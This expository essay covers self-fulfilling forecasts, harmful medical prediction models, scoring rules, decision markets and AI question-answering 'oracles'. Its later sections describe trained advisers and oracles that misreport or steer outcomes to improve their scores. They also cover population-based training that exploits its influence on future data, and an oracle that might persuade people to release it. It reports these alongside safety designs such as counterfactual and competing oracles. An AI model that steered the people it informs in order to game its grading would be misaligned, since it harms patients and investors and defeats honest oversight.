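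Naito and Shirado think that the AI led people to reason like evidential decision theorists, treating their choice as a sign of what was in the box. The participants' own estimates fit this only in part. If the AI is right with probability *a* whichever choice a person makes, the expected payoffs are

- Box B only: 3*a*
- Both boxes: 1 + 3(1 − *a*)

Taking only Box B is better if *a* is above two-thirds. In the second study, participants estimated the AI's accuracy at about 62 per cent on average, with little difference between those who took one box and those who took both. At 62 per cent, Box B alone is worth $1.86 and both boxes are worth $2.14, so even an evidential theorist should take both. Some participants may have trusted the AI more than the average suggests. But about one in six took only Box B even when a random device had filled it, so some people probably chose it for reasons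 unrelated to prediction.

In the fourth study, 201 people played five rounds and learned the prediction after each one. The AI always predicted "only Box B" for half of them and "both boxes" for the other half. In the second group, the share taking only Box B fell but was still 30.6 per cent by the end. The AI's overall accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent although its predictions never changed, which Naito and Shirado describe as a self-fulfilling prophecy. Part of this has a simpler explanation, because Box B was empty in every round for the second group, and they could have learned from their winnings alone to take Box A as well.

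### Two forecasts that would both come true

The bank forecaster can publish 0.05 or 0.95, and whichever she publishes will be correct. The expected squared error is 0.0475 either way, though the depositors would much prefer 0.05. She can't use past data to choose between them, because the data show only what happened after the forecasts she has already published.

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems will often be in this position when the people around them adapt to what they do. Several stable patterns of behaviour may be possible, some far better than others. Details such as the timing and scale of a system's release may determine which one people settle into.

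The forecaster has the freedom Velleman described, except that the self-fulfilling beliefs are the depositors' rather than her own. If she publishes 0.05 to keep the bank open, she is choosing an output for its effect, which makes her an agent in the sense used in work on AI, even though her forecast is perfectly accurate. She could avoid that choice by following a fixed rule, such as publishing the latest observed frequency. But after one panic, she would publish 0.95 under this rule, which would cause another run, and so on indefinitely. Whoever wrote the rule could have foreseen this and chosen a different one, such as always publishing the lowest self-consistent forecast. A forecaster following the new rule would not be choosing its outputs for their effects, but the person who wrote the rule would have made that choice in advance.

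## An adviser who forecasts the result of each option

An election forecast reaches thousands of people, who each decide how to react, but a medical forecast may reach only one doctor. The doctor uses it to choose a treatment, which changes the outcome that was forecast. The forecast can harm the patient even if it is accurate.

### Accurate forecasts that harm patients

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to keep it for patients who are likely to live longest. It uses its records to build a model that predicts whether a patient will survive six months, based on how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital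 stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these were the patients the treatment was helping.

Suppose that half the patients have each kind of tumour, and that their chances of surviving six months are as follows.

| | With radiotherapy | Without radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Fast-growing tumour | 0.4 | 0.2 |

When the hospital treated everyone, 50 per cent of patients survived. Under the new policy, 40 per cent do.

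Hospitals usually check how well a model separates patients who survive from those who don't, which is called discrimination. The standard measure, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. Here it rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because withholding treatment has widened the gap between the two groups. A hospital that looked only at the AUC would think the model had improved.

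Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when this happens for a model that sorts patients into two groups, at a hospital that used to treat everyone or no one. If the hospital now treats only the group with the better forecast, and the treatment doesn't lower either group's chance of survival, the AUC can't fall. The new policy is harmful if it withdraws treatment from a group that benefited, or gives treatment to a group it hurts. Neither result depends on how well the model predicted the old records. In their simulations, the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1 under harmful policies, without extreme treatment effects.

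A helpful policy can make a model look less accurate. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and drugs, and the patients' blood pressure stays up. The model then appears to have exaggerated the risk, and the hospital might stop using it.

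Checking calibration doesn't solve the problem. A model is calibrated if, for example, 40 per cent of the patients it gives a 0.4 chance of survival survive. After the hospital adopts the radiotherapy model, only 20 per cent of those patients survive, so the model fails this test. The sepsis model also fails it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model which is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it has made no difference to outcomes. Either the hospital treats everyone as it did before, or it has changed treatment only for patients for whom the treatment has no effect.

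Retraining can make the harm permanent. If the hospital updates its model with the new records, the forecast for fast-growing tumours becomes 0.2, which is self-consistent for as long as the hospital withholds treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a similar case involving ECMO, a machine that does the work of the lungs. A model gives certain transplant patients a 9 per cent chance of survival, and the hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10 per cent chance. These patients go without it and die, and the retrained model puts their chance at zero. Even if ECMO later improves enough to save such patients, the hospital will have no record of the improvement because none of them receive it.

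Some of those patients would have died on the machine too. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes prophecies that change an outcome from those that change only how it comes about. The hospital's records look the same in both cases, so they can't show which forecasts did harm. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier forecasts influenced, and learning from patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast. This should help, but doctors may have had good reasons for treating those patients.

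### Forecasting the outcome under each treatment

A forecast based on past records assumes that doctors will go on treating patients as they did before. Suppose the hospital had given radiotherapy to nine in ten patients with fast-growing tumours, chosen at random. The model would then forecast their survival at

0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.38

The 0.9 is a forecast of what the doctor will do. If she adopts the 0.38 as her own credence while she is deciding, she is relying on a probability for her own act, which Spohn's principle forbids. Even if one rejects the principle, the 0.38 is a poor guide, because she wants to know whether to treat this patient and the 0.38 was calculated on the assumption that she probably will.

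She needs the 0.4 and the 0.2 separately. These are interventional forecasts, P(survive | do(treat)) and P(survive | do(don't treat)). *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) calls them predictions under interventions and explains why they are hard to get from records.

One of their examples is PREDICT, a model of heart disease built from the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For a certain woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication, it forecasts an 11 per cent risk of heart disease within five years. If a doctor changes the entry to say that she doesn't take the medication, the forecast falls to 8 per cent. The medication probably isn't causing the extra risk. People take it because they have had high blood pressure, which is dangerous and which the model doesn't fully record. The 8 per cent is a conditional forecast. It estimates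 the risk for similar women who don't take the medication, so it's the wrong number to use in deciding whether she should stop. A model built only from people who don't take the medication would also forecast about 8 per cent, because fewer of them have had high blood pressure.

Leaving treatment out of the model causes a different problem. An early model of pneumonia deaths, intended to identify low-risk patients who could stay at home, gave patients with asthma a low risk. But those patients had done well because hospitals gave them intensive care. Van Geloven and colleagues find a similar weakness in QRISK3, which doctors in the UK use to decide who should be offered statins. Its developers did not account for people in the data who started taking statins later, so a person may seem to be at low risk because similar people soon began treatment.

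Randomised trials avoid these problems because they assign treatment at random, but they are often small and exclude many kinds of patient. To use ordinary records instead, researchers have to measure everything that affected both the choice of treatment and the outcome. They also have to assume that they have missed nothing important, which they can't confirm from the records. More data and more powerful models of the same kind don't remove the need for this assumption, because they would only predict more precisely what happened to people whom doctors chose to treat.

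Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, think the warnings go too far. They reject a claim that models which ignore causation are futile at best and harmful at worst, and point out that such models are meant to estimate a person's risk, not to show what would reduce it. That is a fair defence of a model that doctors use to decide whom to monitor closely or what to tell a family, but it doesn't apply when a doctor withholds radiotherapy because of a low number.

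Many developers intend their models to guide treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies of models for ECMO patients. All 58 used only patients who had received ECMO, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it. An October 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence in central nervous system autoimmune diseases*, reports that most available models still forecast how patients will do under their current care rather than compare treatments.

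There is little evidence about models in use. Balcarcel and colleagues find little sign that intensive-care models have improved outcomes, and their example of a harmful loop is hypothetical, like the radiotherapy case. The best test would be to give the model to some randomly chosen hospitals or teams and compare their patients' outcomes with those of the other hospitals or teams. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI focuses on predictive performance, which can improve while patients do worse.

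### Grading only the chosen option

Suppose an adviser knows that a patient has a 0.6 chance of recovering with treatment A and a 0.1 chance with treatment B. The adviser reports a probability for each, the doctor gives the treatment with the higher reported probability, and someone grades the forecast for that treatment once the result is known. Nobody can grade the other forecast, because nobody sees what the other treatment would have done.

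The grader uses the quadratic score, which is a proper scoring rule. If the adviser forecasts recovery with probability *r*, the score is 2*r* − *r*² − (1 − *r*)² if the patient recovers and 2(1 − *r*) − *r*² − (1 − *r*)² if not. When the true chance is *p*, the expected score is

p² + (1 − p)² − 2(r − p)²

For a single treatment, the adviser does best on average by reporting honestly (*r* = *p*). The last term is then zero, and the average score is *p*² + (1 − *p*)².

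- Honest about both: the doctor gives A, and the expected score is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52.
- Says 0.05 for A and 0.1 for B: the doctor gives B, and the expected score is 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82.

The adviser earns more by understating A, which leads the doctor to choose B and lowers the patient's chance of recovery from 0.6 to 0.1. The adviser isn't penalized for the false forecast because nobody grades it. The forecast for B is correct, so someone who checked the adviser's record would find it perfectly calibrated. The steering pollster made an event more predictable by publishing an extreme forecast, whereas this adviser gets the doctor to choose the option whose result is already more predictable.

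Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm pointed out this problem in 2010 and proved that if the chooser always takes the option with the best forecast, no symmetric scoring rule gives an adviser the right incentives. The quadratic score shows why, since it rewards an adviser who is correctly certain that a treatment will fail as much as one who is correctly certain that it will work. For cases where success and failure are the only possible results, they also found asymmetric rules under which an adviser names the better option and forecasts its result honestly.

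The problem also affects decision markets, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. Traders forecast the result of each option, the decision maker picks the one with the best forecast, and the bets on the other options are cancelled. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. Traders earn money by improving on the previous forecast. The market's forecast chance of profit is 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks the chance for solar is only 1/3.

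If she only corrects the solar forecast, the company picks wind, so her correction doesn't count and she earns nothing. If she also says that wind has no chance, the company picks solar, which is the worse investment, and she expects to earn 2/9.

### Sometimes choosing the worse option

Chen and colleagues show how to make honest forecasts pay for every option. The doctor must give each treatment some chance of being chosen, and the grader divides the score by that chance. Suppose she gives the treatment with the better forecast 95 per cent of the time and the other 5 per cent of the time. An honest adviser then expects

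0.95 × (0.52 / 0.95) + 0.05 × (0.82 / 0.05) = 0.52 + 0.82 = 1.34

The probabilities cancel, so the adviser expects to earn as much as if the grader had seen the results of both treatments. An adviser who says 0.05 for A still expects 0.82 from B but −0.085 from A, for a total of 0.735.

Chen and colleagues compare the doctor to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If she is more likely to mark some questions than others, students will concentrate on those. To avoid this, she must mark each question on at least some exams, and give more weight to the ones she rarely marks.

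Chen and colleagues also prove that a market that rewards honest forecasts for every option must have some randomness in the decision. In the example, one patient in twenty gets a treatment that the doctor believes is much worse, which lowers the average chance of recovery from 0.6 to 0.575. She can give that treatment less often, but the scores for those rare cases then become very large. At one patient in a thousand, the grader has to multiply the score by a thousand. Chen and colleagues concede that people may not believe a decision maker who says she will sometimes choose an option she knows is bad. A doctor may reasonably choose at random when she doesn't know which treatment is better, as in a trial, but doing so is hard to justify after reading forecasts of 0.6 and 0.1.

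Random choice also addresses another objection to decision markets. Suppose traders bet on whether a patient will recover if the doctor chooses surgery, and they expect her to choose it only if she finds the patient strong enough. The price will then be high partly because choosing surgery would be a sign of strength. If the doctor relies on the price, she may operate on a weak patient. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, by the blogger Dynomight, makes the same objection to futarchy, Hanson's proposal to govern by decision markets. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* puts it in philosophers' terms, saying that such markets follow evidential decision theory. In his reply, *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson notes that prices conditional on random decisions solve the problem. This works because a random choice of surgery isn't evidence of the patient's strength, but it requires somebody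 to make decisions at random.

### Paying the adviser when the patient recovers

Another solution is to give the adviser a stake in the result. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study an adviser who recommends one option and forecasts its result, and a chooser who always follows the recommendation. They prove that any rule for rewarding the adviser that makes honesty the best strategy amounts to giving or selling the adviser shares in the chooser's success.

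Suppose an adviser can buy shares that each pay 1 if the patient recovers, and the price per share rises as the adviser buys more. An adviser who forecasts recovery with probability *r* gets *r* shares for a total of *r*²/2. The price has then reached *r* per share, so the adviser does best to stop buying when *r* equals the true chance of recovery.

- Recommends A and says 0.6: 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.18 = 0.18
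- Recommends A and says 0.9: 0.6 × 0.9 − 0.405 = 0.135
- Recommends B and says 0.1: 0.1 × 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.005

The adviser therefore recommends the better treatment and forecasts its result honestly, and the doctor never has to choose at random. But she learns less. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such a rule can reward an honest report only of the recommended option's expected value to the chooser. If the doctor also wants to know how likely a particular side effect is, rewarding accuracy about that would encourage the adviser to recommend treatments with predictable side effects. In an extreme case where the best treatment leads to one of four equally likely results and a useless one always fails, the quadratic score would give an honest adviser 0.25 for recommending the best treatment and 1 for recommending the useless one.

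The doctor also has to decide what counts as success. If the shares pay out only when the patient survives, the adviser will recommend a treatment that slightly raises the chance of survival even if it causes great pain. And when she consults several advisers, she can't let any of them bet against the patient's recovery, because anyone who did would profit from bad advice. This restriction removes much of what makes ordinary prediction markets useful, since in those markets someone who thinks a forecast is too high can profit by betting against it.

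### Setting advisers against each other

*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes using two or more advisers and rewarding each for outscoring the others. The doctor goes by the most favourable forecast she receives for each treatment. If one adviser says 0.05 for A and the other says 0.6, she gives A. The first adviser's expected score is then −0.085 and the second's is 0.52, so the first loses by 0.605. Neither adviser would gain by steering the doctor to B, because two honest forecasts for B earn the same score. The paper proves that the doctor chooses the best option whenever the advisers are in equilibrium, meaning that no adviser could do better by changing only their own forecasts.

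This works less well if one adviser knows more than the other. Suppose B's true chance of success is 0.5 but the second adviser honestly puts it at 0.1, and both know that A's is 0.6. If the first adviser is honest, the doctor gives A and the advisers tie. If the first says 0.65 for B, the doctor gives B, and the first expects to outscore the second by 0.455 − 0.18 = 0.275. The first adviser therefore gains by steering the doctor towards the treatment that the second understands least.

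An adviser may also have a stake in the choice from the start, such as a fee for every operation. Craig Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) proposes scoring rules that compensate such advisers for what they lose when their honest forecast leads to a decision they dislike. Setting the compensation requires knowing how much they would lose.

None of these solutions has become standard. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) says using market forecasts to make real decisions still appears to be hard. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) treats the solutions as interchangeable ways of grading advice against something the advice can't distort. Where possible, it grades a recommendation against an outside fact that comes to light whether or not anyone follows the advice. For example, a laboratory test might later show which kind of infection a patient had, and so which drug was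 right.

### Is the adviser still only predicting?

The adviser that understates A is an agent in the sense used in work on AI, even if it does not aim to mislead the doctor and a developer simply kept the version that scored highest.

An adviser with shares is also an agent in this sense. It recommends A because A will make the shares pay. Unlike the first adviser, it wants the result that the doctor wants. The 0.6 it reports is still a forecast, but when it makes a recommendation, it chooses what to tell her. If she always follows the recommendation, the adviser in effect controls the treatment. An adviser that knew this and weighed the treatments against each other would come close to being an agent in the philosophers' sense as well.

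Under Chen and colleagues' rule, the adviser has no reason to steer the doctor toward either treatment. The expected score for a given set of forecasts is the same however likely she is to choose each treatment, provided she might choose any of them. The adviser can therefore forecast the results of A and B without predicting or caring which one she will choose. This is the clearest case of an adviser who influences a decision while only predicting, but it depends on some patients getting the worse treatment.

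A developer could avoid that problem by training the adviser only on completed randomised trials and never grading it on the patients it advises about. No reward would then depend on what the doctor chose. But the forecasts would become outdated when treatments improved, as they did for the transplant patients, and the developer would need new trials to correct them.

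## A question-answering system rewarded for accuracy

In the medical case, the adviser raised its score by misreporting a treatment that the doctor then rejected. A system that answers one question with one number has no rejected option to misreport, but it can still raise its score if its answer changes the event it forecasts. AI safety researchers use "oracle" to mean a system that only answers questions. Some have hoped that even a very powerful oracle would be safe, because it can affect the world only through its answers.

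Suppose investors ask an oracle for the probability that a young company will survive the year. They all read the answer, and they invest more if the probability is high. As in the election, the company's true chance of surviving after the oracle publishes q is f(q) = 0.1 + 0.8q. The developer grades the oracle by squared error, so the oracle's expected loss is 0.1 + 0.6q − 0.6q², the same as the pollster's.

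*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) splits this kind of loss into the squared gap between the answer and the true chance, f(q), and the variance of the event, f(q)(1 − f(q)). Even a forecaster who knew the true chance would still incur the variance.

| Answer | True chance of survival | Squared gap | Variance | Expected loss |
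|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.0025 | 0.21 | 0.2125 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.0025 | 0.21 | 0.2125 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The self-consistent answer, 0.5, has no gap, but it has the highest variance. Answers of 0 and 1 are each off by 0.1, but this error lowers the score far less than the reduction in variance raises it. Both answers score equally well.

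Since the grade doesn't depend on whether the company survives, a small difference in predictability can determine which answer the oracle gives. If f(q) were 0.05 + 0.8q, the expected loss would be 0.15 for an answer of 1 and 0.05 for an answer of 0. The best-scoring oracle would therefore announce certain failure, and 95 in 100 such companies would fail. If it gave the self-consistent answer, 0.25, only 75 would fail.

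### Selecting and refitting

Suppose a developer tests a hundred versions of the oracle, with answers spread evenly from 0 to 1, and keeps the twenty with the lowest losses. These are the versions that answer below 0.1 or above 0.9. If she makes slightly altered copies of them and repeats the process, she ends up with answers close to 0 or 1, even if she never thought about steering anyone. Consequence-invariant training would rule out this kind of selection.

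A second developer publishes one answer, records what fraction of such companies survive, and refits the oracle to that fraction. The same retraining moved the pollster's forecast a fifth of the way to 0.5 each round.

Both developers reduce squared error, but they move the answer in opposite directions. When the answer is 0.4, 42 per cent of companies survive. The second developer treats the 42 per cent as fixed, so a slightly higher answer fits her records better. The first compares what happened under each version and finds an expected loss of 0.244 for an answer of 0.4 and 0.226 for 0.3, so she prefers the lower answer. For an answer q, the slope of the loss is 0.4(q − 0.5) if the records stay fixed and −1.2(q − 0.5) if they change with the answer, so the slopes have opposite signs except at 0.5, where both are zero.

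Picking the top scorer can distort forecasts even when nobody reacts to them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) discusses a set of questions that all depend on which party wins an election. An honest forecaster averages over the two possible winners. A forecaster who answers as if one party were certain to win scores worse on average but is more likely to get the top score.

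Demski's 2019 story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* illustrates the worry about oracles with a machine built only to make predictions, which might start making self-fulfilling prophecies. Demski connects this to inner optimizers, which are parts of a trained system that themselves search for outputs that score well. If training only adjusts the machine to fit past data, it may settle on a self-fulfilling answer without searching for one, as the bank forecaster did. But if training has produced an inner optimizer, the machine might compare possible answers and pick the one with the lowest expected loss. In the company example, that answer is 0 or 1.

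A machine might do this even without a detailed model of itself. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, a follow-up to a post on the same story, points out that the machine could still have a rough outside view of itself. It suggests that a belief in near-perfect predictors could be enough to produce self-fulfilling prophecies.

### When learning systems exploit their influence

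In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested which training methods lead a system to exploit its influence on its own later data. In their first test, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each of which averages zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes less variable in the next round and so easier to predict. The program can accept a larger error now in return for smaller errors later.

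Ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts a program step by step to reduce its current error, almost never found this trick. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many copies of the program at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often learned to make the false prediction, even though the measure of accuracy was the same.

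The second test is a game that a program plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but cooperating earns a full point more in the next. The programs were supposed to consider only the current round, so they should have defected. Population-based training often produced cooperation instead, even when selection took place after every round and so could not reward results over a longer period.

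Krueger and colleagues suggest that this happened because a copy that is cooperating now probably cooperated last time too, and is receiving the benefit. They found the same effect without any selection among copies in Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the reward of each action from experience. In three of five runs, the program kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. It usually repeated its last move, so most rounds in which it cooperated followed cooperation and earned a reward of 0, while most rounds in which it defected followed defection and earned −0.5. In the terms used for the barometer, the program relied on a conditional forecast of its reward when it needed an interventional one.

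As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved the programs among several copies of the environment, so that each program inherited the results of another's last move. This brought the behaviour down to nearly the level of ordinary training in both tests, except in some cases with small populations. The remedy did not work in their third experiment, a simulated news site that recommends articles. There, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed the readers' interests faster and by more. After a few hundred steps, nearly all the remaining readers were usually of one type. Because they had written the readers' reactions into the simulation, the experiment shows how selection can exploit such reactions but does not measure how strong they are in real readers.

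In the later paper *Joint Scoring Rules*, discussed in the previous section, Rubi Hudson trained a small model to forecast the results of eight possible actions for a simulated user, who tended to choose whichever looked best. The training took account of how each forecast changed the user's choice. The model's forecasts for the chosen actions became more accurate, but after an early improvement its forecasts across all eight actions got much worse, and the user stopped benefiting from further training. Hudson deliberately included the model's influence on the user in the training, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training would have the same effect.

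Hudson lists several ways a model might come to steer outcomes. It could search among possible answers for the one with the best expected score, or competition between companies could favour models that steer. A model trained only on historical data could also begin to steer after its release, if it had learned to pursue accuracy in general and recognised that its answers had effects. Training only on historical data therefore removes the reward for steering, but does not guarantee that the model won't do it.

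### Changing the scoring rule

Replacing squared error with another proper scoring rule does not solve the problem in general. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, showed that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation of yes-or-no events, and proposed a simple class of rules that avoids this in a model that includes audits. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, proved more generally that for every strictly proper rule, there are cases where exactly one answer is self-consistent but another has a better expected score. If the influence of answers on events varies smoothly and in a sufficiently random way, the best-scoring answer is almost never self-consistent, unless it is at one of the extremes.

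They also limit how wrong the best-scoring answer can be. Under squared error with two possible outcomes, the answer differs from the true chance by at most the steepest slope of f multiplied by the answer's distance from 0.5. For the company, this allows a gap of up to 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, while the actual gap is 0.1. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the average straight-line distance between the reported and true probabilities was 0.10.

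For two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that make the gap arbitrarily small, provided the developer knows a limit on the slope of f. But these rules must penalize the same small error far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. A human expert might lose millions of dollars for an error near two-thirds and a few cents for the same error near one-half. An AI trained this way might learn to forecast well only where errors are penalized heavily. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the gap arbitrarily small.

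Boeken and colleagues propose grading only the squared gap and leaving out the variance. An answer of 0.5 about the company then has a loss of 0, while 0 and 1 each have a loss of 0.01, so the oracle no longer gains by making the outcome more certain. The developer doesn't know the true chance, but she can estimate the squared gap if she sees several outcomes after the same answer. If a fraction *p* of *n* similar companies survive, the estimate is

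(p − q)² − p(1 − p)/(n − 1)

This is correct on average for any *n* of at least 2. It can't be used for an event that happens only once, such as the survival of a company unlike any other. It also gives every self-consistent answer the same grade, so an oracle asked whether a bank run will happen could still choose between predicting calm and predicting panic.

### Setting oracles against each other

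The competition that Hudson proposed for advisers can also work on the company. Suppose investors go by the average of two oracles' answers, q₁ and q₂, and the developer grades each oracle by its own loss minus the other's. The true chance is now 0.1 + 0.4(q₁ + q₂), and the first oracle's expected grade is

0.2[(q₁² − q₁) − (q₂² − q₂)]

A lower grade is better. The first oracle can't change the part of its grade that contains q₂, and the rest is lowest at q₁ = 0.5, whatever the second oracle answers. Suppose the second oracle answers 1 to steer the event and the first answers 0.5. The average is then 0.75 and the true chance is 0.7. The second oracle's loss is 0.3 and the first's is 0.25, so the second gets the worse grade. Making the event more predictable no longer improves an oracle's grade, because it lowers both oracles' losses equally.

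Hudson's theorems are about forecasts of what would follow from each possible response, such as investing or not investing. If the published answers affect the company only through that decision, the forecast for each response is the same whatever the oracles publish. This requires a detailed enough list of responses. In Hudson's example, a professor asks which restaurant she would enjoy most without listing the dishes, so a forecast that she won't enjoy her meal can lead her to order something cheap.

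Hudson proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of competition gives the right incentives, and infers that those incentives are unlikely to arise by accident. In the simulation with eight actions, competition kept the model from learning to steer. When a model had already learned to steer, training it against a slightly different version of itself stopped it from steering faster and more completely than training in which its forecasts had no influence. However, an oracle with better information can still gain by steering people towards what its rival has the least information about.

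### Grading only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, took a different approach, which they call the counterfactual oracle. They assumed the worst about the oracle, supposing that it is extremely intelligent and that at least one possible answer would persuade people to release it from their control. Their design works like this:

1. The oracle produces an answer.
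2. A random device occasionally hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system waits to see what happens and grades the answer by a proper scoring rule.
3. The rest of the time, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

The oracle is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer, so it can't increase its reward by manipulating readers. It does best by forecasting what will happen if nobody sees the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same point with a causal diagram in which the actual state of the world has no effect on the reward.

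If the company would have a 0.3 chance of surviving with no forecast published, the counterfactual oracle answers 0.3. On most occasions people read this answer, and the true chance becomes 0.34. Armstrong and O'Rourke ran an experiment in which an oracle forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Each company's real profit was 70 per cent of what it would have been without a forecast, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 on its own made 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The self-consistent forecast would have been 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. During training, the oracle's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones.

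Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects that such an oracle describes the wrong world, because anyone who reads the answer knows that somebody has read it. This objection is serious if investors want to know how the company will actually do, but it matters less for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask an oracle about future risks want predictions that will prove false because someone acts on them. For example, an engineer who asks whether a dam will fail wants to know what will happen if nobody repairs it.

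The design also has practical limits. The oracle learns only from hidden answers, which might be one in a hundred. The automatic system must grade those answers without human help and without being open to manipulation. If people ask whether a medical treatment will work, they must test the treatment when the answer is hidden. They also must not put the same question to a second oracle, because if the first oracle predicted that they would, it would forecast a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant that hides answers only in the world model the system uses for planning, so no real answer is ever hidden.

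Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design limits the oracle to a short list of answers that its developers consider safe. This makes it harder for the oracle to persuade people to release it, but doesn't stop it from steering events with its answers. An oracle that can say only "yes" or "no" about the company can still make either answer 90 per cent likely to be right by giving it. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept this, and advise against asking such an oracle about anything that its answer could turn from unlikely to likely.

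Heitzig would rather let people read and react to the answers, but remove the oracle's choice among self-consistent ones. The oracle would publish a set of probabilities instead of one. This must be the smallest set that contains exactly the chances that could result if readers acted on some part of it. For the company, if a higher figure never makes investors invest less, the answer is the range from 0.3 to 0.5. The lower end is the chance if the oracle publishes nothing, and the upper end is where repeated refitting from 0.3 would settle.

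Once Heitzig has chosen the rule, the oracle has no choice about its answer. The smallest set can leave out some self-consistent answers, so he offers a variant that includes them all. Proper scoring rules are hard to design for sets, so it is unclear how to train an oracle to answer this way.

### Is either oracle an agent?

Under the causal test from the first section, a system is an agent if it would have behaved differently had its actions affected the world differently. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would have been the same size if the pipe had been wider. Kenton and colleagues also discuss a thermostat. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, so the thermostat alone fails the test. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known that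 the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes.

The same is true of most trained AI systems. Once the first developer's selection has fixed the oracle's answer at 1, the oracle will answer 1 however investors react. To apply the test, we have to ask which versions she would have kept if investors had reacted differently during the selection. If they had ignored the oracle, and the company's chance had been 0.5 whatever it said, she would have kept the versions that answered close to 0.5. The oracle and its selection together are therefore an agent. The second developer's refitted oracle would have reached 0.5 in both cases.

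A better test of agency than whether an answer would change under a different f is whether it depends on the effects of giving that very answer. Only the selected oracle's does. The refitted oracle can look like an agent on the first test, because it would have settled at 0.75 if f(q) had been 0.3 + 0.6q. But it would have settled there only because more companies survived in its records, and it would follow the records in the same way if it couldn't influence the event. If 42 per cent of companies survived last time, it answers 0.42, whatever effect publishing 0.42 will have.

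Kenton and colleagues' full procedure also identifies the goal that a system's behaviour serves. The experimenter changes how the goal depends on other things, then checks whether the system adapts and whether the adaptation disappears when the system's output can no longer affect anything. In one of their examples, a program has one part that acts and another, the critic, that forecasts the reward and is graded by squared error. The procedure classifies the critic as an agent whose goal is accuracy. By the same reasoning, both oracles are agents, and so is a weather forecaster trained by squared error, because each would have given different answers under a different grading rule.

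Changing the company's fate can serve that goal for the selected oracle but not for the refitted one. The refitted oracle's records are complete before the developer fits it to them, so no answer can improve the fit by changing the records.

Even so, a system's behaviour can depend on influence through the records used to build it. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposal to reward a recommender system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for real clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change the user. But if developers built the model from data on how earlier users reacted to recommendations, the system's behaviour still depends on how recommendations change people. The original diagram of the proposal didn't show this dependence.

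The most common objection to the test is that its result depends on how the system is described. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that one reasonable choice of causal variables can reveal an agent where another reveals none. Kenton and colleagues accept that their results depend on the variables chosen. If a description leaves out the variable a system pursues, the procedure will label one of that variable's causes as the goal. The procedure also merges agents that share a goal, so it could treat an oracle and a developer who both aimed at the same score as one agent. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) objects to judging agency from outside at all, because this leaves out the internal mechanism by which a system starts an action. A philosopher who thinks that agents must deliberate could agree, since the test would count an oracle as an agent even if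 it never weighed one answer against another.

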